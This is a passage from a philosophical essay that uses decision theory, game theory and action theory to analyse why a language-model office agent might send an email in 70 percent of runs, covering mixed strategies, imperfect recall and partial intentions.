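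Arntzenius stresses that such a credence is not a decision to act with a certain probability. People hardly ever have a chance device in their heads that could make the choice for them. If they did, setting the device would be a further act, and they would face a different decision problem. He admits that his view is odd, because it implies that decision theory evaluates credences about acts rather than the acts themselves. The view also doesn't settle what the agent does next. If the office agent's credence of 0.7 is accurate, the agent will send in 70 percent of runs, but the credence only predicts that frequency, and something else has to produce it.

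### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

Other philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have credences of this kind. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a betting argument. Suppose the office agent prefers sending to waiting, and someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if it sends. The agent can win the £1 by doing what it already prefers, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below £1. If an agent's credence is the rate at which it will bet, the agent must be certain that it will send. But then waiting is no longer a real possibility for it, and a theory of rational choice has no option left to rule out. Levi allows that the agent might have some other sort of probability for its own acts that does not guide its bets, but he calls this a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

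Rabinowicz, the target of Levi's paper, had replied in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that offering a bet like this changes what the agent is likely to do, so the agent's willingness to bet does not reveal its probability. Hájek (2016) goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejecting the main arguments for the thesis and proposing several theoretical roles for credences about one's own options.

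Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. If we define credences by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s, a deliberating agent has no credences about its present options. But we can easily build a wider model that includes them. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that makes its own forecasts of what the agent will do. Together, the agent and assistant have a probability for the act, even if the agent alone does not. Liu and Price also find that James Joyce, a leading opponent of Levi, counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have counted as intentions. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

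The engineer who counts the office agent's sends is in the assistant's position. Levi's argument gives no reason to doubt the engineer's 0.7, because the engineer is not the one choosing. But the argument does make it harder to attribute the same credence to the agent. To show that the agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will send, one would have to show that this figure affects something besides the final draw, perhaps how the agent plans for a reply it may never receive.

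### What the training text records

A language model can acquire a 70:30 split without being unsure about approval, about the best act or about itself. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people have written. Its score on each prediction is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Suppose that in some situation writers choose A with frequency f and B otherwise, and that the model gives A probability q. Its expected loss is

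L(q) = −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = f. The curve rises on both sides, so this is its lowest point. If 70 percent of the writers chose A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. The expected loss rises to 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and to 1.39 at 0.99, because the loss is then large whenever a writer chooses B.

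Pretraining therefore rewards the model for matching the proportion, even though the writers may all have been certain of what they were doing. In a sense the resulting 0.7 still expresses uncertainty, since it is the right credence for a reader guessing what the next writer did. But this is uncertainty about what another writer did, and no one but the office agent is writing its email. The software takes a prediction of what someone would do and carries it out as an action.

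In practice, the probabilities match frequencies only approximately. Exactly the same situation rarely appears many times in the training data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Later training with rewards can also shift the probabilities far from their pretrained values.

### Two populations of writers

Two different populations of writers can both choose A 70 percent of the time overall. In the first, every writer chooses A with probability 0.7, independently on each occasion. In the second, 70 percent of writers always choose A and the rest always choose B. If a model has only one choice from each writer, the two populations look identical, and the best predicted probability of A is 0.7 for both. Two choices from the same writer can reveal the difference, because they always match in the second population but can differ in the first.

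| First and second choice | Every writer chooses A 70% of the time | 70% of writers always choose A |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 49% | 70% |
| A, then B | 21% | 0% |
| B, then A | 21% | 0% |
| B, then B | 9% | 30% |

After one A, the probability of a second A is 0.49/0.70 = 0.7 in the first population and 0.70/0.70 = 1 in the second. We can infer the kind of writer from the first choice only in the second population, because the writers in the first are all the same kind.

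Most real populations lie in between. If the writers' personal rates average 0.7 with variance v, the probability of a second A after a first is 0.7 + v/0.7. If half the writers have a rate of 90 percent and half have a rate of 50 percent, the variance is 0.04 and the probability rises only to 0.76.

A hundred restarts of the office agent are like a hundred first choices, so they cannot show which population its 0.7 resembles. To find out, the engineer would have to give it two comparable decisions in the same run, with the first still in its context. If it always sends the second draft after sending the first, the split resembles the one between settled writers. However, a language model may repeat an earlier choice simply because text tends to be repetitive, so it would be better if the second decision looked different from the first but called for the same trait. For example, an agent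 that sent the draft without asking might next have to decide whether to accept a meeting on the user's behalf. Accepting without asking would suggest a settled preference for acting promptly, because the agent could not do it just by copying the earlier command.

### Models as mixtures of characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) extends the picture of settled writers to language models in general. A collection of text comes from many people with different beliefs and aims, and a model trained on it learns a smoothed version of what they would all write. The model as a whole need not hold any of their beliefs. But as it generates a document, each word narrows down who the author could be, and later words fit the authors who remain possible.

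He tested this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. One third of its writers accepted one set of propositions, one third accepted a different set, and one third accepted everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small neural network learned to predict the articles without being told who had written them. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent fitted the first kind of writer, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the kind of writer from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. Starting the network in the average state for the first kind of writer made it write that writer's propositions 89 percent of the time.

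On this view, the office agent's 70 percent chance of sending could be the combined probability of the characters who would send. A few randomly drawn words near the start of a run make the agent sound like a brisk assistant or a careful one, and the decision follows from the character, though neither character need have any doubts about it.

One objection is that any stochastic policy can be described as a mixture of characters with fixed plans. In the first population in the table, for example, no writer has a settled habit, but the population's behaviour over two choices exactly matches that of four such characters: one who chooses A twice, one who chooses A and then B, one who chooses B and then A, and one who chooses B twice. Ten choices would require 1,024 characters. Calling a model a distribution over characters is therefore informative only if a few characters account for many choices.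 In the encyclopedia they do, and the network's internal state shows which one is writing.

Andreas concludes that real language models do not infer authors as cleanly as his small network did. He reports that GPT-3 wrote, in consecutive sentences, that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died and that she always made it for them as a child. No coherent author believes both. His account also concerns models trained on text alone, while the developers of an office agent will have trained it further to behave like one particular assistant. That training may reduce the number of characters the model can express, though perhaps not to one. If several remained, one would expect mixtures of orderings like those that Chawla and colleagues fitted, though correlated noise could also explain their data.

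### Whether information closes the split

If a policy splits its probability between actions because it is uncertain, relevant information should move nearly all of that probability to one action. An office agent that was unsure only about whether it had approval to send should almost always send once approval arrives, and almost never after a refusal.

This can also be made quantitative. Arntzenius uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that a rational agent's credence now should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If the office agent gives approval a probability of 0.7 and is about to find out, it should expect to become certain of approval with probability 0.7 and certain of refusal with probability 0.3. A posterior sampler's sending rate will follow the same rule. If the agent still sends in 70 percent of runs after a clear refusal, doubt about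 approval was not causing the split between sending and not sending.

The kind of information that helps depends on what is missing.

| Source of the 70:30 split | What should close it |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the facts | The user's approval or refusal |
| Doubt about which act is best | A statement of how this user weighs speed against caution |
| Unfinished deliberation | More time to reason, with no new facts |
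| A mixture of settled characters | Earlier text that shows which character is writing |
| Writers who each choose A 70% of the time | Nothing about the writer |

Closing the split does not prove that the agent was sampling from its credences. A graded preference also responds to facts, because approval makes sending more valuable. The engineer could distinguish the two by stating in the instructions what proportion of similar drafts this user has approved, and varying that proportion. Suppose that acting correctly beats acting wrongly by 10 units of noise, whichever act is correct. At a stated proportion of 55 percent, a posterior sampler sends in 55 percent of runs. For an agent that applies the softmax to expected utilities, the expected advantage of sending is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1, so it sends in 73 percent. A maximiser always sends. At a stated proportion of 70 percent, the sampler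 sends in 70 percent of runs, the softmax agent in 98 percent and the maximiser in all of them. Raising the stakes should leave the sampler's rate unchanged and bring the softmax agent's rate closer to the maximiser's.

The evidence from current language models supports a weaker conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's scores in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* show that what a model reads affects whether it intervenes, but they don't show whether a model that divides its probability between actions on one prompt would settle on one of them if given a missing fact.

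*The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that the action a model eventually took became much more probable as it reasoned. Some rise is inevitable when one looks back from the action that won, though it may sometimes also reflect doubt giving way to a conclusion. If an agent starts at 0.7 for sending and a random draw with those odds settles the matter halfway through, the probability of the eventual action rises from an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 to 1. Later reasoning steps also need not bring in new facts. Skyrms makes a similar point about deliberation in a passage that Harper quotes, saying that the new information comes from computation rather than perception.

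An older example shows why the test must also vary information about the speaker. Andreas gave GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is wrong. Only the description of Pat differed between the prompts. These are single outputs from a 2022 model, but they suggest a control for the office agent, in which only the style of the assistant's earlier messages changes and the mailbox stays the same. If that removes the split as effectively as the user's approval does, the 70 percent did not simply measure doubt about approval.

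## When is the randomness itself what the agent intends?

An agent with a mixed intention has decided to act by lottery. A tax office that picks returns for audit at random, for example, isn't torn between auditing a particular taxpayer and leaving them alone. The lottery's odds need not reflect how good the agent thinks each act is.

### A guard, a thief and two doors

A guard can watch one of a building's two doors, and a thief can try either. The goods behind the left door are worth 7 to the thief, and those behind the right door are worth 3. The guard gets 1 for catching the thief at either door. In the table, the guard chooses the row, the thief chooses the column, and the guard's payoff comes first.

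| | Left: thief tries the left door | Right: thief tries the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Top: guard watches the left door | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom: guard watches the right door | 0, 7 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the guard always watches the left door, the thief should use the right one. The guard should then switch to the right door, and the thief should go left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has one only if the players can randomise.

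Suppose the guard plays Top, watching the left door, with probability p. Left is worth 7(1 − p) to the thief and Right is worth 3p, which are equal when p = 0.7. If the thief plays Left with probability q, Top is worth q to the guard and Bottom is worth 1 − q, which are equal when q = 0.5. In equilibrium, therefore, the guard watches the left door with probability 0.7.

Both doors are worth 0.5 to the guard. A softmax fitted to the guard's choices would imply a preference for the left door of 0.85 units of noise, but the guard has no such preference. The 0.7 comes entirely from the thief's payoffs, 7 and 3. If the guard's reward for a catch at the left door doubles, Top is worth 2q and Bottom is still worth 1 − q, so the thief's q falls to one third, but the guard still plays Top with probability 0.7. If the goods in the left room drop in value from 7 to 3, the guard's probability falls to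 0.5, although none of the guard's payoffs has changed.

These are comparisons between equilibria. If the guard's reward doubled overnight and the thief kept choosing evenly between the doors, the guard should watch the left door every time until the thief adapted.

### The case against randomising

Since both doors are equally good in equilibrium, it is not obvious why the guard should bother to randomise. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the general argument that randomising never helps an agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent has a probability for each state of the world, and the state does not depend on its choice, then the value of a lottery over acts is an average of the values of the acts:

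EU(lottery) = 0.7 × EU(Top) + 0.3 × EU(Bottom)

The expected utility of randomising between acts is an average of the acts' expected utilities, so it cannot exceed that of the best act. Randomising is therefore permissible when the acts are tied and a mistake otherwise. For example, a guard who thinks a thief is even slightly more likely to go left should watch the left door.

In *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020), Zollman argues that a player who knows the others are playing their parts of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play their own part. Tossing a coin to choose among the tied options doesn't help, because tossing a coin of any bias is itself another option tied with the rest.

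The argument fails if the thief can learn the guard's policy. Suppose the thief watches the building for a month and works out the odds, but cannot predict what the guard will do on a given night. A guard who always watches the same door will then catch nobody. If the guard watches the left door with probability just under 0.7, the thief does best to try that door, and is caught nearly 70 percent of the time. If the probability is above 0.7, the thief goes right and is caught less than 30 percent of the time. A guard who understood this would deliberately choose a probability just under 0.7. A guard guided only by caution would choose 0.5, which guarantees an even chance of a catch whichever door the thief tries.

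Icard sets such cases aside because randomising is obviously useful in them. Zollman gives an example from professional poker. Annie Duke found that her opponent Erik Seidel adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him.

The guard, though, needs the thief to be unsure, and the guard's own uncertainty is a side effect. A guard who could pick a definite door in a way the thief could not predict would be just as happy to do that. Zollman says an agent chooses a mixed strategy if it prefers to be less certain of its own act than it could be. Someone who hasn't decided on tomorrow's lunch does not qualify, because they haven't chosen to be uncertain.

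### Acting without memory

Icard gives two reasons to randomise even when no opponent can read the agent's policy. One is lack of time. If an agent has to act, and the best option it has found so far involves randomising, it should randomise, even though more thought might turn up something better. A footballer taking a penalty cannot work out in a fraction of a second which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance of sending the ball the other way.

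His other rationale is limited memory, which applies even to an agent that can deliberate without time or effort. The best-known example is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one the driver will not remember whether there was another before it.

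A plan to exit leads to the dangerous area, and a plan to continue leads to the motel. No deterministic plan gets the driver home, and the better of the two is worth 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each exit, drawing afresh each time. The driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting, with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

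4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

The driver has to draw again at each exit, because a single coin toss in the bar only chooses between always continuing and always exiting, and neither plan leads home. The Bayesian argument applies to that single toss but not to the repeated draw, whose probability enters the value twice, so that the value is no longer an average of the two plans' values. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that repeated randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may pass through the same situation twice without being able to tell, and that other kinds of forgetting are not enough.

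The plan looks worse from the road. Someone who follows it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so on arriving at an exit the driver gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to its being the first. If the driver now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 now wants to continue with probability 1/3, though nothing unexpected has happened. A published reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argues that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no paradox.

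Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the plan is consistent if we treat the driver as a series of separate selves. Suppose the driver can change only the present decision, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit. Continuing from the first exit is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. The driver has a 0.6 probability of being at the first exit and 0.4 of being at the second, so continuing with probability p now is worth 0.6 × 2p + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6, whatever p is. At the exit, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan, but also no reason apart from the plan to continue with probability 2/3, and so needs something like an intention to keep to what was decided at the bar.

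Zollman considers this perhaps the strongest argument for randomising, and points out that it works because randomising makes it possible to get home, which no deterministic plan does. Icard's examples suggest that the problem is common. In one, a driver will meet 35 stop signs. Running a sign brings a 10 percent risk of a fine of 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total, because wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and run three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan. For this driver, always stopping costs 28.1 and always running the signs has an expected cost of 71, but running each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4. That probability approximates the best plan's quota of three signs in 35 and doesn't measure how tempting any one sign is to run.

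Randomness can also help in how an agent updates its memory. Icard describes an agent with only two memory states that watches coin flips and guesses whether the coin lands heads 99 or 90 percent of the time, with one state for each guess. The best deterministic agent starts by guessing 99 and switches permanently to 90 at the first tails. It is right 68 percent of the time after 100 flips and barely better than chance after 500. If heads instead switches it back to 99 with a probability of about 0.03, it is right about 77 percent of the time however long it watches.

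Separate runs of a language model resemble the driver's separate selves. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's reading, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests but cannot communicate. Suppose a user wants to check about 30 percent of outgoing emails, and the office agent handles each draft in a new run with no record of the others. The agent then cannot tell whether the quota has been met. If nothing in the drafts indicates which ones to check, the natural way to come close to the quota is to select each draft independently with 30 percent probability.

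### Wanting to toss again

Zollman's main doubt concerns agents that strictly prefer a lottery to one of the acts in it. He imagines a traveller choosing between two flights. One is worth 1 for his family and 0 for his career, the other is the reverse, and he has no settled way of weighing family against career. If he judges each option by its least favourable weighting, either flight is worth 0, but tossing a fair coin between them is worth 0.5 under any weighting. He therefore tosses the coin. Once he sees the result, he holds a flight worth 0, so he wishes he hadn't looked and wants to toss again.

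The same thing happens when an agent randomises to be fair. A father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may toss a coin so that each child has an equal chance. If the son wins the toss, the daughter can point out that the chances are no longer equal and ask for another toss.

This problem arises when the agent values the lottery itself above what the lottery delivers. It does not arise for the guard, who gains nothing by drawing again if the thief has already chosen a door and cannot see the guard's draw. One could reply that the traveller should board the flight the coin picked, because an intention is the kind of state that stops people from reopening a question. That would make him consistent over time, but he would still be acting on an option that he now ranks below another toss. Zollman concludes that the cases in which an agent genuinely prefers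 to mix all bring difficulties of this sort.

### Rival accounts of a mixed strategy

In the interpretation so far, the guard plans to randomise. Game theorists have two other interpretations of the 0.7, and the guard doesn't intend a lottery under either.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. For example, if a guard's mixed strategy gives the left door a probability of 0.7, the guard still picks a definite door, and 0.7 is a thief's credence that it is the left one. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes they will do, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

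In this game, the proof starts from the fact that the thief cannot be certain that the guard is watching the left door. A thief who was certain of this would go right, and a rational guard who knew that would watch the right door. The thief cannot be certain about the right door for the same reason, so the thief gives some probability to the guard watching each door. Since the thief knows that the guard is rational, watching either door must be a best choice given what the guard believes, which means that the guard thinks the thief is equally likely to try either. The guard therefore gives both of the thief's options some probability, so both must be best choices for the thief. That is true only if the thief's credence that the guard is watching the left door is 0.7.

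On this account, the office agent's 0.7 would be someone else's credence about the next run. The engineer may well have such a credence, but it cannot explain the count. Someone could have a credence of 0.7 that a guard will be at the left door, even if the guard has firmly chosen that door and is there on all of a hundred nights.

John Harsanyi's 1973 account does produce the frequency. Zollman applies it to a different game, in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player can see. For the guard and the thief, suppose that each has a private whim about the left door every night, which changes the value of choosing it by an amount drawn evenly from between −0.1 and 0.1. In equilibrium, the thief tries the left door on 52 percent of nights. Watching that door is then worth 0.04 more to the guard than watching the other, so the guard watches it unless the night's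 whim is below −0.04, which happens on 30 percent of nights. As the whims shrink towards zero, the guard's frequency approaches 70 percent and the thief's approaches 50 percent. On any given night, both players act on a definite preference, and their choices look random only to an observer who cannot see the whims.

A choice based on a fact hidden from the opponent can be as unpredictable to them as a random one. Zollman describes a simplified poker game analysed by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. Two players each put in $1 and receive a number between 0 and 1. One player's number is face up. The other player, the bettor, sees both numbers and may bet $2 or nothing. If the visible number is 5/12, the bettor should bluff with 70 percent of losing hands, according to their formula. The bettor can do this by tossing a biased coin, or by bluffing whenever their own hidden number is below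 7/24 and never with losing numbers above that. The opponent cannot tell which method the bettor is using.

Zollman considers Harsanyi's result useful for modelling because it explains why players look as if they randomise. But the result undermines attempts to show that players have reason to randomise. When the engineer restarts the office agent from exactly the same state, only the sampler's random numbers can play the role of a player's private information. A few randomly drawn words early in the reasoning could sway the agent either way, as a whim sways the guard, without any plan to randomise.

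### When the best option is a lottery

Economists have also modelled agents that randomise because they want to, even though they face no opponent and have perfect memory. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent that ranks lotteries. Given a menu, the agent considers every lottery it could make by mixing the options and picks the one it ranks highest. It randomises because a mixture can give it a better spread of outcomes than any single option, not because it enjoys randomising for its own sake. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a mixture is never better than the best single option.

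In one such ranking, the office agent scores outcomes for promptness and for caution, and judges a policy by the product of its two expected scores.

| Policy | Promptness | Caution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| Always wait | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Send with probability 0.7, otherwise wait | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Always forward to a colleague | 7.9 | 7.9 | 62.41 |

The two scores for sending add up to 16, and so do the two scores for waiting, so the two average scores for any mixture also add up to 16. Their product is therefore largest when both averages are 8. This happens when the agent sends with probability 0.7, since 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 1 = 8, so the agent chooses that probability. An agent that added the scores instead would be indifferent between sending, waiting and every mixture.

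If forwarding the draft is also an option, the agent never chooses it. Forwarding scores only 15.8 in total, so any mixture that includes it has a product below 64. If the agent can only send or forward, the best mixture forwards in 91 percent of runs and sends in 9 percent, for a product of about 62.5. Sending was attractive mainly because waiting could balance it.

Adding the option to wait raises the probability of sending from 9 to 70 percent. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Random utility models always obey this rule, because a new option can replace sending as the best choice on some occasions but can never make sending the best choice when it wasn't already.

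Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the ranking is continuous and the agent ever randomises for a reason other than indifference, its choices break regularity in some menu. To rule out indifference, they require that the agent still randomise when either option becomes slightly worse. The theorem does not guarantee a violation in every menu, so an experimenter has to choose a menu where one occurs.

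A violation of regularity also doesn't prove that an agent is randomising deliberately. People are well documented to choose an option more often when another that is clearly worse than it is added. The model of deliberate randomising rules this out except when the agent is indifferent, because a clearly worse option can never be part of the best mixture. Buchanan and Foster's finding that a plainly inferior portfolio can shift a language model's preference between two others therefore doesn't support the idea that the language model is choosing its odds.

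An agent can obey regularity and still be randomising on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues compare their model with one by Drew Fudenberg and others, in which the agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty that rises as its choices become more concentrated. That agent also has a reason to randomise, yet it never breaks regularity. If the penalty is τ × p × ln p summed over the options, where p is the probability of each option, the agent's best policy is exactly the softmax with noise τ. This follows from the earlier calculation for training against a reference model, if the reference gives every option the same probability. The same softmax frequencies could therefore come from an agent that compares values noisily or from one that wants to spread its choices.

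### What a mixed intention requires

To have a mixed intention, an agent has to represent the mixture. A loaded die has odds but does not represent them. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players who randomise explicitly know the mixture they have chosen, though they may not know which act they will perform. The office agent could represent its mixture in a line of reasoning about checking three drafts in ten, or in an internal state that changes when the planned odds change.

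The agent also has to favour the mixture for a reason. The guard randomises because the thief learns the odds, and the forgetful driver does so because no fixed rule leads home. If an agent randomises for such a reason, its probabilities should change when the relevant circumstances do. The guard's probability of guarding the left room should fall from 0.7 towards 0.5 as the contents of that room fall in value, and the office agent should ask for confirmation more often if its user wants to check half the emails.

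Randomness can be useful without meeting these conditions. Icard describes experiments by Armando Machado in which pigeons earned food by pecking two keys in balanced sequences. When only the balance of single pecks counted, they learned to alternate left and right. When pairs counted, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. When triples counted, the best repeating pattern was eight pecks long, and no pigeon found it. Instead, nearly all of them came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance. Icard takes this as evidence that animals randomise when a deterministic solution requires too much memory. But rewards for variety could have produced the behaviour without any bird representing the odds.

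Finally, the agent has to be able to carry out the mixture, which takes a source of randomness. Arntzenius doubted that people have a chance device in their heads. Icard replies that cortical neurons seem to fire randomly and that people produce fairly random sequences when they compete for money, though he leaves open whether they can use this neural randomness strategically. A language model gets random numbers from the software around it, but the network still has to make the probabilities of all the wordings that count as sending add up to the planned probability.

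The agent then has to abide by the draw. Roy's *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* (2005) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are relatively stable, control what the agent does, and rule out incompatible options in later deliberation. Roy argues that strategies play this role for ideally rational agents, and thinks the argument extends to mixed strategies. For the office agent, abiding by the draw would mean waiting when the result is "wait", even if sending still looks attractive. If it drew once more whenever the first result was "wait", it would send in 91 percent of runs.

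## Can an intention come in degrees?

An agent with a mixed intention has fully settled on a lottery. On the last of the six readings, the office agent has only a partial intention to send the email, perhaps of degree 0.7.

### Why intention looks all-or-nothing

The standard account of intention is Michael Bratman's, from 1987. In Roy's summary, intentions are stable, control conduct and rule out incompatible options. A passage quoted in *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) adds that an agent with an intention plans further, working out means, preliminary steps and more specific courses of action.

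It is hard to see how an agent could partly intend something. The strengths of competing desires help determine what an agent decides to do, but an intention comes after that decision. Once an office agent has settled on sending a reply at noon, it can tell a colleague to expect the reply and stop weighing promptness against caution. If it only partly intended to send the reply, it isn't clear what the colleague should expect, or whether the agent has stopped weighing the two.

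The same role explains why intentions have to be consistent with one another even though desires do not. The office agent can want the client to have an answer at noon and want the user to read the draft first, even if the user is away until three. If it intends both, it is preparing for two things that cannot both happen, and someone who relies on its plans will be let down. *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (Ferrero, 2016) quotes Bratman's view that agents are under rational pressure to combine their intentions into one larger intention. Goldstein states the requirement as two norms. Noncontradiction forbids intending an act while intending not to do it. Agglomeration forbids intending each of two acts without intending to do both.

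### Two plans for one end

Richard Holton argued in 2008 that all-out intentions cannot account for some sensible planning. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* examines Holton's main example, in which you will lose your library borrowing privileges unless you return or renew some overdue books today. You could drop them off after the departmental seminar, but you know you will probably be lost in thought and cycle straight home. You could renew them online, but the password is on your desk at home, and you would have to bring your laptop. You pack the books and the laptop.

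As long as you keep both the plan to return the books and the plan to renew them on your laptop, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. But returning the books rules out renewing them, so all-out intentions to do each would be inconsistent. A single intention to return or renew the books doesn't explain why you pack both, because you could carry it out with only the laptop.

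Holton calls an intention partial if it aims at some end and the agent has one or more alternative intentions aimed at the same end. Partial intentions still require the agent to take the necessary means, but they need not be consistent with one another, just as someone can have some credence in rain and some in no rain.

Archer first replies that this definition describes the situations partial intentions were supposed to explain, without saying what a partial intention is. Philosophers use partial belief to explain how someone can believe each claim in a long book but not the conjunction of them all, yet nobody would define partial belief as being in that position. The definition also has an odd consequence. If you intend to return the books and then think of packing the laptop as well, your intention to return them becomes partial, even if you are just as disposed to return them as before.

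The second reply is that all-out intentions are enough if we describe them correctly. You intend to keep your borrowing privileges, and to do so you intend to try to return the books and to try to renew them. These intentions are consistent because you can try both. Holton had objected that nobody would say you intend to try to return the books, since the library isn't under siege, and that if you cycle straight home you won't even have tried. Archer answers that forgetfulness is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that you can intend to try and then forget to.

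This explains the packing only if intending to try requires the necessary means. Archer therefore adopts a demanding notion of trying, on which someone is trying to do something only while they do everything in their power that they believe it requires. If Emma has $500 but stops bidding for a vase when the price passes $350, she has stopped trying to buy it. This notion explains the packing, but it also makes an intention to try seem very similar to Holton's partial intention, since both require the means and are compatible with a rival plan.

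Ginet's review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* describes the case more simply. You intend to return the books if you remember, and to renew them if you don't. Archer rejects a similar proposal, on which you intend to return the books and also intend to renew them if you fail to return them. The second intention amounts to intending to return or renew them, and Archer thinks the first already covers this, which leaves no reason to pack the laptop. But intending to return the books does not guarantee that you will. If you expect to forget, packing the laptop is the only way to make sure that you renew them instead.

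Ferrero keeps intention all-out in a different way. He imagines someone who will go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which are on at the same time, but doesn't yet know which is better. The traveller isn't indifferent between them, as he might be between two cookies on a tray. He intends to pursue both options until he can tell which is better or has to choose, and then to pursue only one. Ferrero calls this a pro-tempore disjunctive intention. The traveller may need to make two sets of reservations at first, but his plan is consistent because he never plans to be in both places.

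Holton objects that disjunctive intentions cannot explain particular steps. In another of his examples, a storm has brought down a tree, which you might lever aside, saw up, drag away with a rope or pay a company to remove. He argues that only a partial intention to have the company do it can explain why you phone them. Ferrero replies that the disjunctive plan explains the call once we add your belief that phoning is necessary to keep that option open. The plan also explains why you may have to call now, since you will be busy looking for a saw later. A partial intention to use the company does not explain this by itself, because it doesn't involve a saw.

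Ferrero's point about timing is a good reason to prefer his account, though Holton could say that your partial intentions together explain when you call. The two sides hardly disagree about conduct, since both expect you to prepare for several outcomes, tell others that your plans are open, and drop the alternatives later. They disagree about whether the incompleteness belongs to the attitude or to what the agent intends.

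Neither side assigns a number to how incomplete a partial intention is. Goldstein also says that Holton's partial intentions do not come in degrees. Suppose the office agent wants the client to hear something today. It asks the user to approve the draft and prepares a short holding note in case no approval arrives by five. If it does this in all 100 runs, it has two partial intentions, by Holton's definition, in every run. An agent that settles firmly on sending in 70 runs and firmly on waiting in the other 30 has no partial intentions in any run.

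### A trip to twenty cathedrals

Goldstein uses a different kind of case to argue that intentions come in degrees. In the preface paradox for belief, a historian has carefully researched every claim in her book, but admits in the preface that at least one of them is probably false. She seems rational, although her beliefs cannot all be true. Many philosophers respond that belief comes in degrees, so she can be very confident of each claim but have little confidence that they are all true.

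In Goldstein's version for intention, Susan plans to visit 20 European cathedrals. She works out how and when to get to each, then finds that she can afford only 19 admission fees. She knows from experience that one visit will fall through because of a strike or a special event, so she keeps all 20 plans. Because she can't pay for every visit, she also intends to skip at least one. Her planning seems sensible, but Agglomeration requires her to intend to visit all 20, and Noncontradiction forbids her to intend that while also intending to skip one.

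Her position is easy to describe if intentions come in degrees that behave like probabilities. Suppose that exactly one visit will be skipped, with equal weight on each. Her degree of intention is 0.95 for visiting each cathedral, 0 for visiting all 20, and 1 for skipping at least one. If an agent counts as intending whatever it intends to a degree of at least 0.9, she intends to visit each cathedral and also to skip at least one.

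One could reply that Susan merely intends to try to visit each cathedral. Bratman said something similar about a video game in which a player aims at two targets but cannot hit both. Goldstein thinks this reply becomes less plausible as the number of acts grows, because Susan would then intend none of the 20 visits she has planned in detail. Ginet's approach to the library books avoids this difficulty. For each cathedral, Susan can intend to visit it unless she has already paid for 19 others. Together, these 20 intentions are consistent with her budget, and they still explain why she looks up the trains. The case is therefore compatible with degrees of intention but does not require them.

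### What the degrees measure

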